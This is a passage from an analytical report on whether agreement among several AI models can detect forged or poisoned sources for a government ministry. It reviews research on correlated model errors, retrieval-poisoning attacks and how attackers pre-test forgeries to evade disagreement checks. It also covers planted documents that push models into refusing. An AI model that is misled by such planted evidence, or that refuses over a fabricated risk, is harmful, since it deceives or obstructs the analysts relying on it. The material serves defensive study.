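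*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often a panel is unanimously wrong. In it, four models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items (5.7%), and a check comparing their answers would have flagged none of these. Writing systems are an obscure subject, but exercises in one frontier district are obscure too.

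### Whether a different builder helps

The ministry bought its models from three builders in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models separately affects their agreement on wrong answers. On HELM, sharing a builder raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that they would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time instead of 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared builder added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

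Models from different companies may also not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A ministry with both in its panel would have gained almost no independent check from the second model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They designed a similarity measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to separate shared mistakes from the agreement that accurate models reach by both being right. It is

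*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp).

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that slightly prefers one answer counts differently from one that is certain of it. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with *m* options and models with average probabilities *a* and *b* on the correct one,

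*c*_exp = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*m* − 1).

*κ* is 0 when the models agree as often as independent ones would, and its maximum is 1. Suppose two models give the same answer to 85% of four-option questions, and treat every answer as certain. If each is right 80% of the time, *c*_exp is 0.65 and *κ* is 0.57. If each is right 90% of the time, *c*_exp is 0.81 and *κ* is 0.20, because most of the agreement comes from both being right. The ministry could calculate *κ* for its own panel, but only with questions whose answers it knows.

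Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other builders in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains the trend. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, because difficulty can make models fail together without explaining why more accurate models are more similar.

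Current models' errors are also correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with reference labels. On 400 response pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different builders, 0.40 between Gemini models, and 0.20 between five small open models.

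Part of the 0.56 correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, since three accurate judges would all contradict a wrong label and appear to share an error. When Hossain and colleagues randomly altered up to 10% of the labels for a set of ten open judges, the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation less than that of models that are wrong on 8%. On a second dataset, where the three leading models were right only 71% of the time, their correlation was 0.60, so bad labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

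Separately built models most likely make the same mistakes because their developers collect much of the same web text and then fine-tune the models in similar ways, sometimes on text that other models wrote. Nobody has established how much each of these factors contributes.

A leading model and a small open one shared few errors in this experiment, with an average correlation of 0.07. This suggests adding a weaker model to the panel, but the ministry would then get more false alarms. Based on the average accuracies and correlations, two of the three leading judges would disagree on about 6% of pairs, while a leading judge and a small open one would disagree on about 35%. However, agreement among the leading judges is a weaker check on their errors, because when one is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time.

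### How many independent models a panel is worth

A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors into an effective number of independent models. If *n* models have errors with the same variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is

(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Independent models would give *σ*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

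*n*_eff = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With three models and *r* at 0.56, this is 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. With ten it is 10 ÷ 6.04, or 1.7. The number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many models the ministry adds.

| Average correlation | Where it was measured | Three models | Ten models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors, for comparison | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.21 | Five open models with two prompts each, as judges | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
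| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as forecasters | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the average from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.

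The formula assumes that the models are about equally reliable, that one average describes all the pairs, and that the correlation on the test questions holds for the questions the ministry will ask. Even when all three assumptions are true, the result describes only how much the average error varies. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could replace ten.

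More seriously for the ministry, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often the whole panel is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a general proof, but a small example is enough. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 40. The correlation is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.8. These figures fit two quite different panels:

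| Number of questions | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 120 |
| Exactly one wrong | 180 | 60 |
| None wrong | 780 | 820 |

Panel 1 gives a unanimous wrong answer to 40 questions, and panel 2 never does. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee likewise questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe program failures that depend on the input.

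Chen therefore directly counted the problems that every model got wrong, and found 17 among 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), using 67 models from 21 builders. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any panel of three of these models would have been wrong on at least those 17 problems, and probably on many more.

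The form of the question made a large difference to how often every model was wrong. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 science questions, every model was wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, since 52 models choosing among four options are unlikely all to miss the right one. The 12.7% counts all wrong answers, whether or not they matched. Three models can give three different wrong answers in free text, which would trigger the check, but if they are all wrong on a yes-or-no question, their answers must match.

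The ministry should therefore measure unanimous errors directly, by asking the models questions about the region that it has already answered from reliable records. The 3/*n* rule for false alarms applies here too, so finding no unanimous errors in 300 questions would suggest a rate below 1% on questions of that kind.

### What this means for tampered sources

All these studies measured ordinary errors. Applying their results to forgeries means assuming that models which share ordinary mistakes also tend to be misled by the same false documents. This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it.

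If it is true, the check detects much less than the earlier calculation with the forged call-up notice suggested, because that calculation assumed independence. If the notice changes each model's answer with probability *p* and the changes have a correlation of *r*, the panel of three splits with probability

3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.56, a mediocre forgery (*p* = 0.5) splits the panel 33% of the time instead of 75%, and a good one (*p* = 0.9) splits it 12% of the time instead of 27%.

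This also makes agreement less reassuring. If the detection rate in the ministry's earlier example falls from 80% to 33%, agreement lowers the chance of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200, instead of 1 in 4,000. So small a reduction is hardly worth the cost of two extra models. An adversary who knows what the models have in common can reduce the detection rate further.

### Similar wording and similar conclusions

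Models from different builders also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases when asked for a description of a phone case.

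Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different requests are bound to look dissimilar. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains much of the similarity, but not all of it. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

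The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two main groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found many more kinds of metaphor, although 80.5% of the 750 answers still included a river. The models' metaphors for time were also among the least varied of the twelve subjects the team tried.

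This is consistent with the wide disagreement that Jensen and colleagues found on escalating a crisis. Two models can write similar memos about troop trains, with the same headings and cautious phrases, and reach opposite conclusions in the last line. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, a typical pair of answers with different ideas still had a similarity of about 0.7. If the ministry measures disagreement by comparing embeddings of whole memos, it could miss a split between "exercise" and "mobilisation". It should extract the conclusions first and compare those.

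### Keeping the training data separate

A panel can have a guarantee against planted training data if its builder controls what each member learns from. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into *k* parts with no items in common, trains one model on each part, and takes a majority vote. A hash function turns each item's content into a number that determines its part, so adding or removing an item doesn't move any of the others. One planted item can therefore change only one model's vote.

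Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, since the winner may lose a vote and the runner-up gain it. The result is certain to stay the same if

number of planted or deleted items < (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2.

Suppose 50 models vote on where the neighbour's army holds its autumn exercises. Thirty name a southern training ground, 12 name the frontier district, and 8 name other places. The lead is 18, and each switched vote can narrow it by two, so eight planted items cannot change the result, whatever they contain. Nine could produce a tie at 21 votes each. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the edited version may go to a different part of the data.

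The guarantee also covers deletion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that it extends to backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each of the 50 models learns from only 2% of it. With more parts, each planted item affects a smaller share of the votes, but every model is weaker and the winner's lead can shrink. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half the test images against more than 500 planted ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine. Photographs are harder to learn from a small sample, which probably explains most of the difference.

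*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on this somewhat by using each item in several models while still limiting how many votes the item can affect. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is correct and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

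The ministry's three commercial models have no such guarantee, since a single false web page may be in the training data of all three. The ministry couldn't reproduce the method by training 50 language models, each on 2% of the web, because they would be expensive and much worse than the ones it rents. Each copy of a planted item also counts separately under the guarantee, so a false history copied to 200 websites would count as 200 items unless the builder recognised and removed the copies.

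Training models on separate data doesn't make their ordinary errors independent either. If most honest articles about the district contain the same mistake, most of the 50 models will learn it, and their agreement will be as misleading as agreement among the 27 programs' successors in the ministry's panel.

The ministry can apply the same idea to retrieval with fewer resources by dividing its twenty documents among the three models, so that the forged call-up notice can change only one model's answer. As with separate searches, the models also disagree more when every document is genuine.

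## Attacks that move all the models together

An adversary who knows that the ministry compares its models must change all their answers, because changing only C's would set off the check. A sufficiently convincing forgery might mislead every model that reads it. The adversary can also spread false material so widely that it appears in every model's search results or training data. Both approaches are easier because separately built models share some errors even without an attack.

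### When an attack splits the panel

Suppose *n* models face a yes-or-no question that they would all answer correctly from sound sources. A forgery makes each model yield, meaning that it gives the false answer, with probability *p*. If the models yield independently, all of them yield with probability *p*ⁿ and none does with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The answers match in those two cases and differ in every other, so

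P(split) = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For three models this equals 3*p*(1 − *p*), the formula for the forged call-up notice. The derivative, *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *np*ⁿ⁻¹, is zero only at *p* = 0.5, so a panel of any size is most likely to split when the attack works on each model half the time.

| Chance that each model yields | Three models split | All three yield | Five models split | All five yield |
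|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 94% | 3% |
| 90% | 27% | 73% | 41% | 59% |
| 99% | 3% | 97% | 5% | 95% |

A split is equally likely in the first and third rows, but at 10% the panel usually agrees because the attack has failed, and at 90% it usually agrees because the attack has succeeded. Among attacks that mislead at least two of the three models, the share that cause no split is *p*/(3 − 2*p*), which is 25% when *p* is 0.5 and 75% when *p* is 0.9. The check therefore works best against moderately effective attacks and misses most of the highly effective ones.

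A bigger panel would help, as the table also suggests, if the models yielded independently. It would not help if they always yielded together, because then all of them yield with probability *p*, none yields with probability 1 − *p*, and they never split. A forgery with *p* at 0.9 would fool every model 90% of the time, whether the panel had three members or thirty.

What the ministry needs to know is the joint rate, meaning how often one forgery misleads all the models on the same question. Researchers seldom report it. They usually publish an attack success rate for each model separately, but these rates do set limits on the joint one. If an attack succeeds on model *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the questions on which it fails against at least one model cannot outnumber all its failures added together. So

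P(all yield) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The models must also split at least as often as the difference between the highest and lowest *p*ᵢ. Both limits hold whether or not the models are independent, as long as every model received the same questions and the same planted text.

### What the published success rates imply

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the target system and cannot send it questions. The attacker can only plant one short false passage for each question. In the main tests, the system retrieved three passages per question and gave them to a model. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the planted answer.

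When Hu and colleagues changed the answering model, the attack's success rate stayed between 86% and 92%. The models included DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not used to prepare the attack. Others came from the same Qwen3 family as the attacker's model, so they were a weaker test of whether the attack transfers. If all the models received the same passages, any three of them must have given the same planted answer on at least 58% of the questions, so comparing their answers would have raised an alarm on at most 42%.

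Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *ToxicRAG* to set closer limits. They planted one false passage for each of 100 questions from three public datasets, and gave the same retrieved passages to four small models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. The second and third columns below show their results. The other columns are calculated from these, assuming that a model gave the planted answer only when at least one of the five passages it read was planted.

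| Dataset | Success on each model | Questions with a planted passage retrieved | All four models misled | Possible range for splits | Splits if models yielded independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 86–91% | 100% | At least 53% | 5–47% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | 74–80% | 100% | At least 10% | 6–90% | 64% |
| MS MARCO | 61–63% | 66% | At least 50% | 2–16% | 83% |

In the MS MARCO row, the attack had a success rate of 62%, and the four models split on at most 16% of questions. Multiplying their separate rates, as if the models were independent, predicts a split on 83%. On 34 of the 100 questions, the search found no planted passage, so none of the models could be misled. On at least 50 of the other 66, all four models gave the planted answer. The models shared a search step, which largely decided whether the attack worked on all of them or on none.

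These limits are rough because each result comes from a single run. In a separate run with nominally the same settings, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 71% instead of 88% on Natural Questions, and 56% instead of 62% on MS MARCO. The four models are also small and come from only two families, so a panel of models from three developers might disagree more often.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured lower success rates for a third attack, 49–58% on four older models (Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen). The average was 53%, close to the worst possible rate for an adversary facing a panel. If the attack succeeded independently on each of three models at that rate, they would split on 75% of questions.

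Here too, though, the models shared a search step, which put the planted passage among the five they received for only 77% of questions. If the attack can succeed only on those questions, it misled each model on about 69% of them. Even if the models were misled independently once they had the passage, three of them would split on 49% of all questions rather than 75%, and all three would be misled on 25% rather than 15%. Qian did not test GPT-4, Claude 3 or anything later, and newer models might behave differently.

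### Why plausible evidence transfers better than tuned text

Some attacks use text that a program has adjusted, fragment by fragment, to suit the internal calculations of one model. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such text works on other models. They had full access to two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 billion), and tuned false passages to each.

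| Planted text | Success on Llama 3 | Success on Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| False passage before tuning | 31% | 27% |
| Tuned to the same model | 87% | 92% |
| Tuned to the other model | 41% | 41% |

Tuning the text to one model raised success by 56 points on Llama 3 and 65 on Qwen2, but only about a fifth of that gain carried over to the other model. On GPT-4o, the gain over untuned text was 2 points. A panel of Llama 3 and Qwen2 would have disagreed on at least 46% of questions when the text was tuned to Llama 3, and on at least 51% when it was tuned to Qwen2. A disagreement check handles this sort of attack well.

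The likely reason is that tuned text exploits the particular parameters of one model. A string that strongly affects Llama 3's calculations has no particular reason to affect Qwen2's, since Qwen2 came from a different training run. Plausible false evidence exploits the fact that builders want all their models to answer from the documents they are given, even when these contradict what the model learned in training. A model that ignored a well-written report of a call-up because the news was new to it would be useless for retrieval.

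The passages in *ToxicRAG* are written to exploit this. They present the correct answer as formerly accepted, then describe invented events that supposedly overturned it, with the backing of several institutions. Genuine corrections often read the same way, so a model cannot easily reject the false ones without also rejecting real ones. Lu and colleagues caution that their results do not show why the models adopted the claims, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

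*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with less direct false evidence. The attack planted two passages, neither of which stated the false answer, and the model reached it by combining them. The full attack succeeded 80–90% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, but it included text adjusted in response to the target's own answers, so those rates don't measure transfer between models. Without the adjusted text, the false evidence misled the three models, each from a different builder, on 45%, 42% and 49% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark.

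In the same experiments, the full attack succeeded on only 46% of Natural Questions with the small Llama-2-7B, compared with 88% with Gemini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models often fail to connect the two passages. If so, a weak model might be the only model to disagree on a panel of otherwise strong ones. This is another reason to include one, despite the extra false alarms.

An attack can transfer well between models and still fail often. When Lu and colleagues ran an older attack with one planted passage per question, it succeeded on 30–46% of the questions in Natural Questions, depending on the model. These rates were fairly even but too low to mislead a whole panel reliably. Attacks can also fail when they contradict very well-known facts. Qian attributes about 18% of *SilentRetrieval*'s failures to facts such as the speed of light, where the model gave the answer it had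 learned in training.

Genuine documents also weaken an attack by competing with the planted document. When Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 fell from 60% to 42%. The ministry can expect less of this protection, because army exercises in one frontier district are neither well known nor widely covered.

If the panel agrees on a falsehood, the ministry's last protection is an analyst who happens to read the forged document and finds it odd. Qian had ten people with experience in language research rate 600 documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 15% of the *SilentRetrieval* documents and 7% of the genuine ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They flagged 83% of the documents from an older, clumsier attack. Plausible wording evidently fools people as well as models, though the raters had no reason to know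 the subjects, and a specialist on the neighbour's army might do better.

### Planting across the web

An adversary can publish the same claim in many places instead of perfecting one forgery. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the non-profit suspects they are partly meant for search engines and AI training data.

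In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on a test of ten leading chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, in three ways per claim, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of them, refuted it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. All ten repeated at least some of the claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They collected 416 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Of these, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

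Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Only one of NewsGuard's three versions was neutral, while another presupposed the false claim and the third asked for help spreading it. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed, but this does not show that the network misled it. The two studies also used different claims and different sets of chatbots, several months apart, so it is unclear how much the wording alone explains. The ministry's analyst asks neutral questions, so the lower figure is the better guide to an average question.

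But the ministry's most important questions are unusual. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly when reputable sources have published little on a subject, which they call a data void. An unexpected call-up in an obscure district creates a data void, at least for the first few days. An adversary who publishes first, on fifty sites, may supply most of what any search can find.

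Neither study measured how often several chatbots repeated the same false claim. If each chatbot independently repeated the falsehood on 33% of questions, a panel of three would split on 66% of them and unanimously repeat the falsehood on 4%. Their errors were probably not independent, because some claims are easier to refute than others and a chatbot is more likely to be misled when the search results contain no better sources. Anyone with NewsGuard's individual answers could count the unanimous errors directly.

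The studies also don't show whether the network has changed what models learn in training. Chatbots that can search the web may have found its articles while answering, and some of the answers NewsGuard collected linked directly to them. The difference matters to the ministry because it can block known sites from its searches, but it can't remove their text from a model that a vendor has already trained.

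### Mixed panels

One defense against these attacks is to choose models that differ as much as possible. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested mixed panels of models that judged other models' answers by majority vote. The attacks inserted text into the material under review to change the verdict.

| Judge | Attack success rate |
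|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Mixed panel of three | 39.4% |
| Mixed panel of five | 26.8% |
| Mixed panel of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan measures the improvement from Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable of the five models tested alone. The panel of three was hardly an improvement on Claude 3 Opus, since the difference of 3.5 points is well within the margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. A panel of seven did clearly better than any single model. A ministry with three models might therefore have gained about as much by choosing the most resistant one as by forming a panel.

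Maloyan also states that mixed panels reduce attack success much more than panels from a single family, whose members tend to be wrong together. This is the most important result for choosing models, but the evidence for it is "preliminary experiments" without published figures. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, though its size is hard to guess. Kim and colleagues, who studied ordinary errors, found that models from the same builder shared only slightly more wrong answers than models from different builders.

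The experiment also differs from the ministry's problem because some of the attacks contained commands to the judge. A builder can train a model to ignore commands inside a document, but not to ignore the document's evidence, which the ministry needs it to use. Mixed panels might therefore do worse against forged notices than they did in the experiment.

Maloyan's procedure sends a case to a person when too few models support the winning verdict. The results omit how often this happened. If an attack misled two of seven judges, the majority would still be right and the split would be a useful warning, so this disagreement check might have caught more attacks than the vote defeated. It might also have sent many sound cases for review.

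### Separate feeds for each model

The *ToxicRAG* results suggest that a shared search step does more to keep a panel of models in agreement than a shared developer does. If each model gets a different share of the sources, a single forged source can affect only one model's answer.

An adversary can defeat random assignment fairly quickly by planting copies of a forgery. If the ministry assigns each document at random to one of three models, three copies reach all three models 22% of the time, five copies 62% and ten copies 95%. It is better to divide the documents by origin, so that A reads official notices, B reads news reports and C reads residents' posts. An adversary who controls fifty websites could then fill B's feed without reaching A's. The drawback, again, is more false alarms.

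Dividing the documents works well against the two-part evidence in *InceptionRAG*. When the software assigns the two passages at random, they go to different models about two-thirds of the time, and neither model has enough to deduce the false answer. When both go to the same model, only that model can be misled, and the models disagree. Dividing the documents also makes it harder for the models to deduce a true answer that depends on two documents.

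Another option is to let each model search with a different retriever, the program that ranks documents by relevance. Qian prepared passages for one retriever and then tried five others, which ranked them in the top ten for 57–73% of questions. The attack succeeded 39% of the time on average with these five, compared with 58% on the original retriever. If three models using three such retrievers were misled independently, the attack would mislead all three on about 6% of questions, compared with roughly 25% if they shared a retriever. But the passages in *Confundo* appeared in the results for nearly every question with each of the six retrievers Hu and colleagues used, so separate searches would do almost nothing to keep an attack like that from reaching every model.

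A defence modelled on RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately, reduced the success rate of *SilentRetrieval* from 58% to 38% with five passages and 31% with ten. Adding two changes to the search step lowered it to 21%, but answers took eleven times as long.

### Undisclosed and changing panels

The ministry could keep its choice of models secret, but Maloyan considers this kind of secrecy unjustified as a defence because attacks prepared on one open model succeeded on another 50.5–62.6% of the time. The *Confundo* experiments support this view even more strongly, since an attacker with no information about the target still succeeded on most questions.

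Hiding which models are on the panel does help against tuned text, which lost about half its effect on an unfamiliar model in tests by Wang and colleagues. But tuned text would usually make the panel disagree anyway, so the check would probably notice it even without secrecy. Secrecy helps least against plausible evidence, which the check would probably miss. Still, hiding the models takes little effort and forces the adversary to prepare for more possibilities.

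Changing the panel from one question to the next adds protection that secrecy alone doesn't. Suppose the ministry has access to six models and draws three at random each time, and a particular forgery persuades four of the six. If the panel were fixed and the adversary knew its members, the forgery might persuade all three and never raise an alarm. With a random draw, it persuades all three members only 20% of the time, and the panel splits the other 80%. The adversary must persuade all six models to be sure of avoiding a split.

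The ministry would have to measure the baseline disagreement of fifteen pairs of models instead of three, and remeasure five of those pairs whenever a vendor replaced a model. A random draw also does nothing against a forgery that persuades every model, and the separate rates in *Confundo* suggest that such forgeries are common.

### Attackers who know the defence

Adversaries can buy the same commercial models the ministry uses. If a forgery has an independent 0.5 probability of persuading each of three models, it persuades all three only one time in eight. But an adversary who tests twenty versions in private has a 93% chance of finding at least one that persuades all three, and can discard the rest. This removes the attacks that persuade only some of the models, which the check is best at detecting. The chosen version might still split the real panel, because models vary from run to run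 and the adversary doesn't know what else will be in the feed.

Research on image recognition shows the risk of relying on defences that nobody has tested against attacks designed to defeat them. An adversarial example is an image with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a neural network give it the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published methods for detecting such images and defeated all ten with new attacks designed with the detectors in mind. One method, which measured how much a network's output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, held up better than most because it forced them to make larger changes to the images, but it also failed.

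He, Wei and colleagues (2017) then asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one, in a paper subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. Two of the three combinations they studied look for disagreement. One compares a network's output for an image with its output for simplified versions of the same image. The other compares networks that specialise in telling different groups of objects apart, and treats an image as suspicious when they disagree. In both cases, an attacker who knew about the comparison could make small changes to an image that satisfied all parts of the defence at once.

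Unlike the ministry's adversary, those attackers knew the networks' parameters and could calculate which change to an image would bring every output closer to the wrong label. Nobody outside the vendors can do that for a rented model, and text is harder to adjust gradually than the brightness of a pixel. But a forger who relies on plausible evidence doesn't need the parameters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks also defeat most of twelve published defences for language models, usually with success rates above 90%.

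Adapting an attack to a defence did not always restore its full success rate. Qian added a reranker, a program that re-sorts the retrieved passages by relevance, which reduced the success rate of *SilentRetrieval* from 57.5% to 46.8%. Adapting the attack to the reranker raised the rate to 51.2%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. When Qian combined the reranker with a second search method, the adapted attack recovered only a sixth of the loss. Adapting also increased the time needed to prepare each document from 15 minutes to between 42 and 51, which would probably not deter a state. Qian did not adapt the attack to a system that reads each passage separately, so the 21% success rate against the strongest defence may underestimate what an adapted attack could achieve.

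## Attacks that create disagreement to cause doubt or delay

The adversaries discussed so far wanted the ministry to believe something false, and the check made that harder. Another adversary may only want to stop the ministry from acting on something true. If that adversary knows that disagreement between the models leads to an inquiry, they can use the check to choose when the ministry's analysts stop work and which documents they examine. The planted material serves its purpose as soon as someone has to spend time investigating it, even if the inquiry then exposes it.

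### Why a split is cheap to cause

To cause an alarm, a forger needs to change only one model's answer, rather than all three as they would to deceive the ministry without one. A forgery too poor to deceive the panel can therefore still disrupt it. Suppose a forgery changes each model's answer 20% of the time, independently. The models then disagree on 48% of questions, and all three give the false answer on only 0.8%.

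Text tuned to one model also suits an adversary who wants models to disagree, because little of the gain from tuning carries over to other models, as Wang and colleagues found. This poor transfer would be a serious problem for an adversary who wanted the models to share a false belief.

The adversary may not need to forge anything to make models disagree. If the neighbour's army announces a real exercise in vague terms in the same week that it calls up reservists, models can disagree about the announcement, and the analysts will find no tampering.

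### What an adversary gains from an alarm

One aim is to discredit a true source. Suppose the army really is mobilising and document 14, the call-up notice, is an authentic leak. The adversary can't remove it, but can circulate a copy with an absurd detail, such as a regiment that the army disbanded years ago. Some models then discount the call-up and others don't. An analyst who traces the disagreement to the notices and finds the altered copy may reject the original too.

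An adversary can do the same to a whole newspaper, more slowly. The running score described earlier rises with each split, falls with each agreement and flags a source at +5. If the adversary forces a split on half the questions that rely on a sound newspaper, its split rate rises from 20% to 60%. The score then climbs by an average of 0.2 points per question, and the ministry wrongly flags the newspaper after about 25 questions.

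An attacker can delay a decision with a single well-timed alarm, whereas using up the investigators' time takes many alarms, on almost any subject. For example, if ministers meet at six and a proper search takes four hours, a disagreement between models at three o'clock forces them to either decide without the result or postpone the decision.

In the slowest of these attacks, the adversary trains staff to ignore alarms. For weeks, they cause disagreements between the models that lead to nothing important, then plant the forgery that matters once people have stopped looking carefully. Axelsson expected ordinary false alarms to cause the same alarm fatigue, but here the adversary controls how fast it develops.

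The aims of discrediting a source and training people to ignore alarms partly conflict. Discrediting a source works best when a ministry takes every alarm seriously, but training people to ignore alarms works only if they stop doing so. A ministry that responds to one attack by changing how much it trusts the check therefore becomes more vulnerable to the other.

### Documents that stop a model from answering

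A planted document can also make a model refuse to answer, or say that it doesn't know, instead of giving a wrong answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) argues that such a blocking attack is harder to notice than a false answer. Models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons, and a refusal like "the documents do not contain enough information" gives an analyst no specific claim to check, such as whether a regiment exists.

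Shafran and colleagues tested this on six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with 100 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, they added one document to the collection. A program had revised the document's text over many rounds based on the target system's responses. The model usually received four genuine documents as well. The added document blocked 28–73% of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the retriever and the kind of refusal they aimed for. Models with high scores on published safety tests tended to be easier to block, probably because cautious responses score well on those tests.

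Against a panel, this attack would mostly have stopped just one model from answering. Documents prepared on one of the six models blocked the others on 0–19% of questions, and blocked larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on no more than 13%. The planted text was also easy to detect, since most of it was gibberish. Its average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents.

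Those models are now old, and a newer attack has neither weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, describe TabooRAG, which plants one fluent document per question. The document contains no commands, but it describes an invented risk that makes answering appear dangerous, discriminatory or illegal. In one example, the question asks for somebody's identity and the document describes a court order that protects it. The model then refuses for the same reasons it would refuse a harmful request.

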